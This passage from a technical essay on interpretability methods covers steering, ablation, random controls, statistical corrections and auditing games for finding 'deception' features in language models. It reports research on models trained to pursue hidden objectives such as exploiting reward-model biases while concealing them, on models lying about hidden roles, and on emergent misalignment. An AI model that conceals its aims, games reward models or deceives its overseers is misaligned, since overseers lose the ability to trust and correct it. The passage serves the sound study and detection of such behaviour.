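| SAE, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the original SAE scores, and they attribute the rest of that improvement to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also drops concepts whose features steer badly, while the other methods were tested on every concept.

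Jørgensen and Hansen used another method to get SAE steering close to LoRA. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 good matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Prompting still did better, and they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

Both studies show that some features steer well. But a feature in a readout was chosen because it was active, and AxBench suggests that its label is a poor guide to what it will do. AxBench tests whether a feature can insert a new topic into an unrelated answer, so its results don't rule out that the feature affected the original passage.

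### Strength, overlap and backups

In the earlier example, "secrecy" had a strength of 4 on the token "safe" and a maximum of 40. Templeton and colleagues got Claude to plan a lie by clamping their secrecy feature at five times its maximum, which would be 200 in our example. The whole activation had a length of about 43, so clamping would stretch it to about 200. Layers generally rescale their input to a standard size before processing it, so everything else in the activation would reach them at about a fifth of its usual size. The model might then behave oddly because the information about the rest of the message is so much weaker.

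The effect of steering can reverse as the strength grows. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a judge gave a model's unsteered answers an average fabrication score of 6.2. Subtracting a direction derived from the model's spontaneous deceptive responses lowered the score to 2.3 at a strength of 0.5, but raised it to 20.4 at 1 and 35.8 at 1.5. Six random directions gave scores between 3.1 and 11.8 at the highest strength. A researcher who tried only 0.5 would conclude that the direction promotes fabrication, while one who tried only 1.5 would conclude that it suppresses fabrication. Coherence had fallen from 100 to 80 at 1.5, which suggests that damage from steering explains at least some of the rise.

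Strong steering along one feature's direction also causes large changes along directions that overlap with it. If "secrecy" has a cosine of 0.3 with "missing money", adding 40 units of "secrecy" adds 12 units along "missing money", which never exceeds 8 otherwise. Adding 4 units adds only 1.2. Features can also need different amounts of steering to produce the same effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the position of a feature's neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts the amount it needs.

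Ablation has the opposite problem, because a model may have more than one route to the same output. Suppose the model writes "safe" if either of two features is active, and both are:

$$m = \min(1,\; f_1 + f_2), \qquad f_1 = f_2 = 1$$

Ablating either feature alone leaves $m$ at 1. The slope is also zero, so attribution misses both features. Ablating them together lowers $m$ to 0. Real models have such backups too. For example, the circuit behind the Mary and John sentences includes attention heads that take over when the usual ones are switched off. Feature splitting can have a similar effect, since a narrower feature may keep supplying the same concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that features pointing in similar directions to a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so it makes sense to ablate a feature's close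 neighbours with it.

A model may also correct itself partway through a steered answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that did this when steered, but not in about 2,500 unsteered trials per model. When a model corrects itself, measuring only the first few words would overstate the effect of steering on the finished answer.

### Why random directions are essential

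Any large enough change to an activation will affect what the model writes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature almost eliminated a model's refusals on both safe and unsafe prompts. Someone who didn't know the feature was random could have called it a refusal feature.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, show how often this problem could affect published claims. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical records until the models could leak names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each model, type of data and layer (three layers per model), they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text, giving 36 cases. They subtracted twice the feature's strength, which leaves it at a negative value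 that the SAE could never produce.

Seventeen of the 36 interventions worked by the usual measure, a clear drop in the private text's log-probability. The researchers then required the effect to be at least five times that of a random direction of the same size on two measures, and only one case passed. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions suppressed the private text more than the selected feature did for all four types of data.

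The choice of random directions for comparison matters here too, as it did in the tests of reconstruction error. For names at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the selected feature easily beat completely random directions, but 14 of 20 other feature directions from the same SAE had a larger effect. In the one case that passed, also for names in Llama, the selected feature beat all 20. That intervention changed accuracy on general and medical questions by at most one percentage point, whereas two of the failed interventions lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

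Sometimes no strength removes a behaviour without this kind of damage. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports that, for one murder-related feature, every setting that brought murder rates close to zero also made many responses break down.

### A worked design

Suppose the hypothesis is that the "secrecy" feature makes the model more likely to tell the owner that lost money is safe. A reasonable test would go as follows.

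Researchers should use 20 pilot scenarios to choose the layer, the tokens to edit, the strengths and the scoring rule. They should write these choices down before the main test and not reuse the pilot scenarios. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) is a good example because it preregistered four of its five experiments and lists later deviations.

Detecting a fall in false reports from 60% to 40% takes about 100 independent runs per condition, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390. Continuations of the same scenario aren't independent. With 100 scenarios, four continuations of each and a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios, the 400 runs give about as much information as 210 independent ones.

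To test whether the "secrecy" feature is necessary for lying, researchers can ablate it in 100 scenarios where the model often lies. To test whether it is sufficient, they can add it at strengths of 2, 4 and 8 in 100 scenarios where the model usually admits the loss. Its strength in the original message was 4.

As controls, researchers should repeat the ablation and the steering at strength 4 with 20 other feature directions from the same SAE, including some plainly unrelated ones such as "cooking". Each control should use the same tokens and the same size of change. If "secrecy" were no different from the controls, it would have a larger effect than all 20 about 5% of the time (1 in 21). A researcher who tests ten features needs about 199 controls for each to keep the chance of any false positive at about 5%. For a group of features, the controls should be random groups of the same size,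 as in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026).

Running the same interventions on 500 ordinary questions shows how much they damage the model's ordinary answers. Scorers should mark each message to the owner as false, honest or neither, because a garbled message contains no lie but isn't honest. They shouldn't know which intervention produced which message.

The results might look like this, with 400 runs for each percentage:

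| Condition | False reports when the model often lies | False reports when it usually admits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 10% |
| "Secrecy" ablated / added at 4 | 41% | 26% |
| Range across 20 control directions | 53–65% | 6–14% |

The two extra strengths bring the total to 18,400 short messages, which is manageable for a small model. If accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed and few messages were garbled, the invented results would support the claim that "secrecy" contributes to false reports in these scenarios. They would also show that other causes matter considerably, since the model still lies in 41% of runs without it.

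### Deception features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, base a much larger claim on a few labelled features. They told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding the output back in, then asked about any direct subjective experience. Seven commercial models reported experience in 66–100% of trials. Under three control prompts, six of them almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus often did under two.

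For the steering experiment, they used Llama 3.3 70B and the SAE described in Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. They selected features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they steered two to four of the features together, at −0.4 to −0.6 to suppress them or +0.4 to +0.6 to amplify them.

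The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with its deception and role-play features suppressed, and in 16% of 50 with them amplified. If these claims were role-play, one would expect amplifying the features to produce more of them. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

#### The controls they ran

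Berg and colleagues tried the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of them truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, which they take as a sign that the features govern honesty in general. They also repeated the steering after the three control prompts, with 20 trials per condition, and got no claims of experience whether the features were suppressed or amplified. Steering had no systematic effect on how the model handled requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, so they argue that suppression doesn't just switch off the model's safety training.

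A difference of 80 percentage points in samples of 50 is clearly not chance. But Berg and colleagues report no comparison with random directions or unrelated features, so the size of the effect is little evidence that deception is involved. Suppression and amplification had opposite effects, which is some evidence that steering didn't simply damage the model, although adding and subtracting a random direction could also push the answer in opposite directions. The TruthfulQA result compares two steered models, so amplification may simply have damaged the model's answers.

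The control prompts are also less informative than they look. In log-odds, 96% is 3.2 and 16% is −1.7, so steering could be shifting the log-odds by about 2.4 in either direction from a starting point of 0.8. Suppose the model would say yes once in 3,000 trials after a control prompt, a log-odds of −8. The same shift upward would raise this to about once in 265, and a sample of 20 would most likely still contain no yes. Steering may therefore shift the log-odds equally after every prompt, but have a visible effect only where yes and no were both already fairly likely. The tests on harmful content have the same problem, because most of their scores were at or near the bottom of the scale.

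#### Rival explanations

The labels may be wrong. While the same model played their game of hidden roles, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered features from a Goodfire SAE, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model kept lying about its role whether they turned the feature fully down or fully up, as it did with the other deception features they found by searching the labels. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model mentioning bananas. Even allowing for the limits of their study, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the deception features control honesty.

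Alternatively, the steering may weaken a trained habit of denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with refusals made models report more about their internal states. Berg and colleagues' tests on harmful content are evidence against a general loss of safety training, but steering may weaken a denial of consciousness much more easily than a refusal to write violent content.

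Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such denials through the training of a small open model, OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" was very rare in the initial training text, but appeared more than 2,000 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used afterwards. The finished model answered no in 23 of 25 samples when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when also told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Changing the prompt can therefore greatly change the answer without any direct intervention on a feature, at least in a model of about 1 billion parameters.

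Šekrst thinks the model probably draws its affirmations from human descriptions of experience, without representing them as a performance. Deception features would then have nothing to detect, a possibility Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. Šekrst also considers a trained denial no better evidence than a trained affirmation, so showing that the denials are a habit wouldn't prove the affirmations true.

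The obvious next test would be to steer random features of the same size. It would also help to reverse the question, so that answering "no" claims experience. A third test would be to steer the model while it answers other questions about itself, using questions where the correct answers are known and the unsteered model's answers are evenly split. If suppression made the model more accurate on all of these questions, the honesty explanation would be much more plausible.

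### What remains open about belief and intention

Even a perfect test would show only that a feature helps cause an answer. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) derives a "consciousness vector" from answers that affirm or deny being conscious. Šekrst objects to this kind of experiment because steering such a direction shows that the report depends on the model's earlier internal processing, not that it depends on the state reported. A direction that makes a model say "I am conscious" could have the same effect in a model that isn't conscious.

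Ablating a feature can stop a model from lying without showing why it stopped. Similarly, someone can make a thermostat turn off the heating by warming its sensor, which changes its reading of the room, or by lowering its target temperature. If ablating "secrecy" makes the model admit the loss, the model may no longer be aiming to hide it. But it may instead have stopped treating the owner as someone who would object, or started treating the message as an internal log in which losses are routine.

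These possibilities imply different behaviour in other situations. A model trying to hide the loss should also avoid mentioning it to the owner's accountant, and should be more willing to report it once the owner already knows. Ablating "secrecy" should change what the model tells the accountant but have little effect on what it reports once the owner knows. A researcher could check both with the same controls as before, although a model that had only learned how embezzlers behave in fiction might also pass these tests.

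## Comparing features across many transcripts

Ablation and steering can show that a feature affects the model's output, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how someone chose the feature. Often they read one transcript, noticed a striking label and reported it. Even if the label is accurate, this is weak evidence that anything unusual happened, because dictionaries are very large and serious misbehaviour is rare.

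### Ten thousand unusual features

Take each feature's highest strength in a transcript, and call the feature unusually active if that strength is above its own 99th percentile, a level it passes on only 1% of ordinary transcripts. This sounds like a strict test. But a dictionary of a million features has a million chances to pass it, so the average number of unusually active features in an ordinary transcript is

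$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000$$

If one label in a thousand mentions deception, manipulation, concealment or something similar, about ten of those 10,000 features will have alarming labels. Features labeled "secrecy", "betrayal" and "covering one's tracks" could easily all be more active on an honest message to the account owner than on 99% of other transcripts.

Related features tend to be active together, so some ordinary transcripts have no alarming features and others have dozens. The average number per transcript is the same as it would be if the features were active independently. A transcript with dozens looks especially damning, but it may only contain a scene from a crime novel.

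Very rare features lower the average. If a feature is active on only 0.2% of transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, so it passes the test on 0.2% of transcripts instead of 1%. Even if every feature were that rare, an ordinary transcript would still have 2,000 unusually active ones.

Choosing a transcript after seeing its features makes this worse. Someone who searches 10,000 ordinary transcripts for the most alarming one will probably find features active at levels that occur only once in 10,000 transcripts.

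### When deception is rare

Now take a single feature that a researcher chose in advance and tested carefully. It fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. So when the feature fires, the chance that the transcript is deceptive is

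$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

The answer depends heavily on how common deception is among the transcripts under study and on how often the feature gives a false alarm:

| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | Chance of deception, 1% false alarms | Chance of deception, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

The model was probably honest in a randomly chosen transcript even if the feature fires on it, but the same reading could be strong evidence of dishonesty if the account owner has already complained that money is missing.

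An 8% chance is still about 80 times the original 0.1%, so the feature would make a good filter. People could read the 1,089 flagged transcripts and find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. Anthropic's search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts used this kind of filter. A second feature would help, but only if its false alarms mostly fall on different honest transcripts. For example, "deception" and "false statements" might both fire on the same crime novels, in which case adding the second feature would not rule those novels out.

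### Building matched comparisons

Better evidence comes from comparing features between many transcripts that show a behavior and many that don't. The researcher should either write down which features to test before looking at the transcripts, or count every feature in the dictionary as a candidate and correct for that many comparisons.

The two sets should differ only in the behaviour. Otherwise, a feature may separate them by some other difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe an SAE feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the feature mostly fired on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop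 and the human texts with a space.

It helps to include negative examples that contain the worrying content without the worrying behaviour. In a 2025 study of harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such examples by changing the instructions around harmful prompts, for instance to ask only how many words the text contained. A feature that responds to harmful words will fire on these prompts even though the user isn't asking for anything harmful.

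One comparison set is rarely enough, because every way of matching leaves something else different. For the invented agent that lost the money, three sets would rule out most of the obvious alternatives. The table shows whether each kind of feature should differ between the agent's false report and the comparison text:

| Comparison text | "missing money" | "reassurance" | "false statements" | The model's own false reports |
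|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same message, when the money really is safe | yes | no | yes | yes |
| An honest report of the loss | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A colleague's false message, which the model is checking | no | no | no | yes |

Only a feature for the model's own false reports should differ in all three rows. A researcher who used only the first row could mistake a "missing money" feature for a deception feature.

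Comparing false and honest replies sampled from the same prompt matches the context perfectly, but any difference between their features may only reflect the different words in the replies. The model's activations are identical until the replies diverge, so the features can differ only after that point.

### Setting thresholds on ordinary transcripts

Whether a strength of 4 is high depends on the feature and the kind of text. The usual solution is to run the model on a large set of ordinary transcripts and set each feature's threshold at a chosen percentile. These transcripts should be the same kind as the ones under study, and about as long, because a feature's maximum strength tends to rise with length. A threshold taken from short web pages could make nearly every long agent transcript look suspicious.

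Ordinary transcripts may also contain the behaviour the researcher is looking for. If one in 1,000 is deceptive, a set of 10,000 contains about ten deceptive transcripts. A good deception feature might be strongest on those ten, and a threshold at the 99.9th percentile would then be too high to catch many deceptive transcripts. Reading the top few dozen transcripts before fixing the threshold is therefore worthwhile.

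Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of data. If a feature stays below its threshold on 3,000 new honest transcripts, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a flagged transcript has only a 47% chance of being deceptive when deception occurs in 1 in 1,000 transcripts (see the first table).

### Correcting for the search

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. Some parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models often has similar problems. In one demonstration, it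 uses a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To see what it requires, take matched pairs of transcripts, one deceptive and one honest. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to be stronger in either, ignoring pairs in which it is silent in both. With a single pair, about half of all the irrelevant features that are active will therefore be stronger in the deceptive transcript. With $n$ pairs, the chance that an irrelevant feature is stronger in the deceptive one every time is $1/2^n$:

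| Features tested | Significance level after correction | Pairs needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 25 |

Even with the correction, searching a million features takes only five times as many pairs as testing one, if the feature is stronger in the deceptive transcript in every pair. Real features are less consistent. A feature that is stronger in the deceptive transcript in 80% of pairs needs about 25 pairs to pass when the researcher tests 20 features, and about 80 when the researcher tests a million. Each pair should come from a separate scenario, as in a steering test.

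Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features overlap. A researcher can instead swap the "deceptive" and "honest" labels at random within each pair, recalculate every feature's difference, and record the largest one. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher keeps only features whose real difference exceeds at least 95% of the recorded values. The Benjamini–Hochberg method may be more useful for early searches, because it limits the expected share of false finds instead of trying to avoid any. At a 5% limit, a list of 200 features should contain no more than about ten false ones on average.

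#### Beating chance isn't always enough

A real correlation can still be uninteresting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on the trained model and on $B$ altered copies, such as copies with random weights, and then calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real model}}{B + 1}$$

As with the 20 control directions in the steering test, 20 copies are just enough for a significant result.

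The study applied this to probes that read sentiment from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, as in Heap and colleagues' tests of random models, so the comparison measures only what training added and doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

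The right comparison depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a feature can find deceptive transcripts, comparing it with shuffled labels is enough. If the claim is that the model registers deception in a way that the words alone don't reveal, the feature should also beat a classifier given only the words. Neither comparison tests the claim that the model intends to deceive. The study lists this mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as a separate failure from statistical error, and collecting more transcripts doesn't fix it.

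None of this is necessary for exploratory work, which the study exempts. Browsing one transcript's features is a good way to find ideas to test, but it is a problem when a report presents those ideas as findings without testing them.

#### Effect sizes and held-out cases

With enough transcripts, even trivial differences become statistically significant. If a feature fires on 1.2% of 100,000 deceptive transcripts and 1.0% of 100,000 honest ones, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 50,000 tries. But the feature is almost useless for judging a single transcript, since its firing raises the odds of deception by only a fifth. A report should give both firing rates with their uncertainty, not just a p-value.

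The features that score highest in a search also tend to look better than they are, because they scored highest partly by luck. Testing them on scenarios that weren't used in the search removes this bias. It also requires a much smaller correction for multiple testing. If a search of a million features yields ten candidates, the researcher needs to correct for only ten tests.

Testing a feature on held-out cases of the same kind may overstate how well it generalizes. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 on held-out English text. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. A feature that detects false reports about money may do similarly badly on false reports about software tests, so it's worth holding out at least one whole type of task.

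### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also run two versions of a model on the same prompts and see which features changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

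The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 bad answers in areas such as health, law and code, and trained other copies on correct answers in the same areas. They then searched for the responsible features in four steps:

1. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens. The SAE had 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average had risen and kept the top 1,000.
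3. They steered the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tuned the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially by giving the model a villainous role. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Subtracting the features made the misaligned models behave better. This is a partly independent check, because the team had selected the features for their effect in the original model.

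The "toxic persona" feature ranked tenth by increase in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a list of the top nine features would have included none of the ten. Guessing from the training data would probably have missed them too, since someone investigating a model trained on insecure code would probably search for features about code.

The comparison with correct answers is the study's main strength, because it rules out changes that any fine-tuning would cause. The "toxic persona" feature's average rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. That result is less impressive than it sounds, since the team had used many of the same models and the same prompts to find the feature. Its behaviour in new settings is more informative:

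- When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.
- The feature also rose in a model trained on examples of cheating at coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment but did worse on separate tests of deception.
- Some models became slightly incoherent after training on text written by people and gave some misaligned answers, but the feature was not very active in them. The team thinks that this is a different phenomenon.

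These results suggest that the feature could give early warning of one type of misalignment. A company that trains hundreds of model variants would also need to know how often the feature's activation rises in harmless ones.

The method has also worked outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after similar training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant fell. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

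A feature found this way might still describe the change without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to rule this out by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions.

Wang and colleagues note that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it with a ready-made set of prompts, and could detect it with an automatic grader. The training was also brief, so the misalignment was probably among the largest changes in the model. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick these four out of the 100, and couldn't have tested their effect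 on an unknown behaviour.

### Comparing whole datasets

SAE features can also show how two collections of text differ, whether people or models wrote them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran every document through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of the 65,536 features in its SAE were active. For each feature, they calculated the share of documents in each collection that activated it, then ranked the features by the difference between the two shares.

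They then used those features only to generate hypotheses. They wrote new labels for the top 200, had a language model turn them into at most ten proposed differences, and had another model check every document for each difference. A wrong label was therefore unlikely to lead to a false conclusion, though it could waste some effort.

For example, they compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Methods that used only language models found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much.

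Their best example involves the training data of Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 training conversations, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many of the mathematical answers included the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that looked for correlations in the same data missed this one. The researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, particularly for questions with several parts and a named character, and even in some answers about code.

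This method describes the transcripts rather than the model that wrote them, because it doesn't use that model's activations. If a "deception" feature in Llama is more active on one company's transcripts than on another's, the first company's transcripts contain more of whatever activates that feature in Llama.

### Probes trained on labelled examples

Anyone who has collected labelled transcripts for a comparison can also use them to train a linear probe. The probe learns a weight for every number in the activation, so it doesn't depend on whether the dictionary has a suitable feature. This makes it the obvious baseline for testing a claim such as "the deception feature detects false reports".

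Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on activations in 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard ways to train a probe on activations, then from those five plus SAE probes. An SAE probe did best in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

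The team also shows how easily a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. When both types of probe read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's maximum over the whole text while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Once the team let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. The team's own summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared in this way.

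Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE probes generalise better to new situations. This was plausible because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental details of the training data. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect users with harmful intentions, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

| Type of probe | Result |
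|---|---|
| Linear probe on the whole activation | nearly perfect, including on the new prompts |
| One SAE feature | couldn't fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on new ones |
| SAE features, after further SAE training on chats | closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, and a better choice of features wouldn't have recovered it. Partly because of these results, the Google DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year.

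Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He argued that they test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe to generalise. A member of the team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they miss a useful direction that a linear probe finds. Marks seems right that the results don't show what a dictionary contains. But the reply matters more for someone who wants to know whether a transcript is deceptive, because a single "deception" feature is likely to be a worse detector than a probe trained on good examples.

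### Known and unknown concepts

A broader defence is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that the negative results concern concepts the researcher had named in advance, as in detecting harmful intent or steering towards a given topic. The positive results mostly come from open questions, such as which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. A probe can't answer a question like that, because nobody knows which examples to label.

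This fits the evidence quite well. Wang and colleagues didn't know that a "toxic persona" was involved until they found it with the SAE, and Jiang and colleagues found "I hope it is correct" without looking for it. Smith and colleagues also used SAE features to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and then removed those differences. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in datasets, so SAEs aren't always necessary for discovery either.

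The defence also does little to support most reports of a "deception" feature, because deception is a known concept and comparing the feature with a probe is fair. When the concept is unknown, the researcher has to search the whole dictionary, where false finds are most common.

The two methods work well together. For the agent that lost the money, a researcher could search half of the matched scenarios for features nobody had thought to look for, then test the best ones on the other half alongside a linear probe. If the probe caught 95% of the false reports and the features caught 60% at the same false alarm rate, the probe would be the better detector. The features might still be worth studying if, for instance, one of them tracked whether the owner was likely to check the balance.

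## Confirming a reading with other methods

A claim about a model's thoughts is hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. An auditing game provides one, because one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim and other people, who don't know the aim, try to find it. These games are the best evidence that reading top features can work.

### A model with a hidden objective

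The best-known game of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for similar tasks.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 mistaken preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why.

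Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model also acted on five preferences that it had not been trained to act on, so it had probably learned the general aim and not just a set of specific behaviours.

Auditors could learn something about the original model from its text alone. When researchers had it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% of the samples mentioned reward-model biases. If samples are independent, a set of 20 would include at least one such mention about 91% of the time. The same method almost never worked on the replica, which was trained more thoroughly not to confess.

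### What the SAE contributed

The interpretability audit in the original game used an SAE trained on the invented documents as well as other text. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

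But the agents succeeded only with an SAE trained on the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison and suggests that the SAE may have worked as a complicated way to search the training data. A plain search can be quicker. In the paper's tests, agents with access to the documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fake Oxford study almost immediately.

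An SAE can still link a behaviour to the documents that explain it, which a text search can't do. In the replication, the researchers took a public SAE that had never been trained on the documents, added up each feature's strength on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used needless decimals, recommended films or told people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study.

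I wouldn't count this as a success for reading labels, though.

 

In the original Llama, the feature was mostly active on chemistry and technology, so a label written from ordinary text would probably have misled auditors. The researchers also knew the answer when they looked, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### A benchmark of 56 models

One game can't show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with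 each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

The SAE tool was essentially a top-features readout. It ran 50 generic prompts, took the 50 strongest features on each token, and kept the tokens whose features shared a theme, as judged by a language model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it provided little benefit on any type of model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

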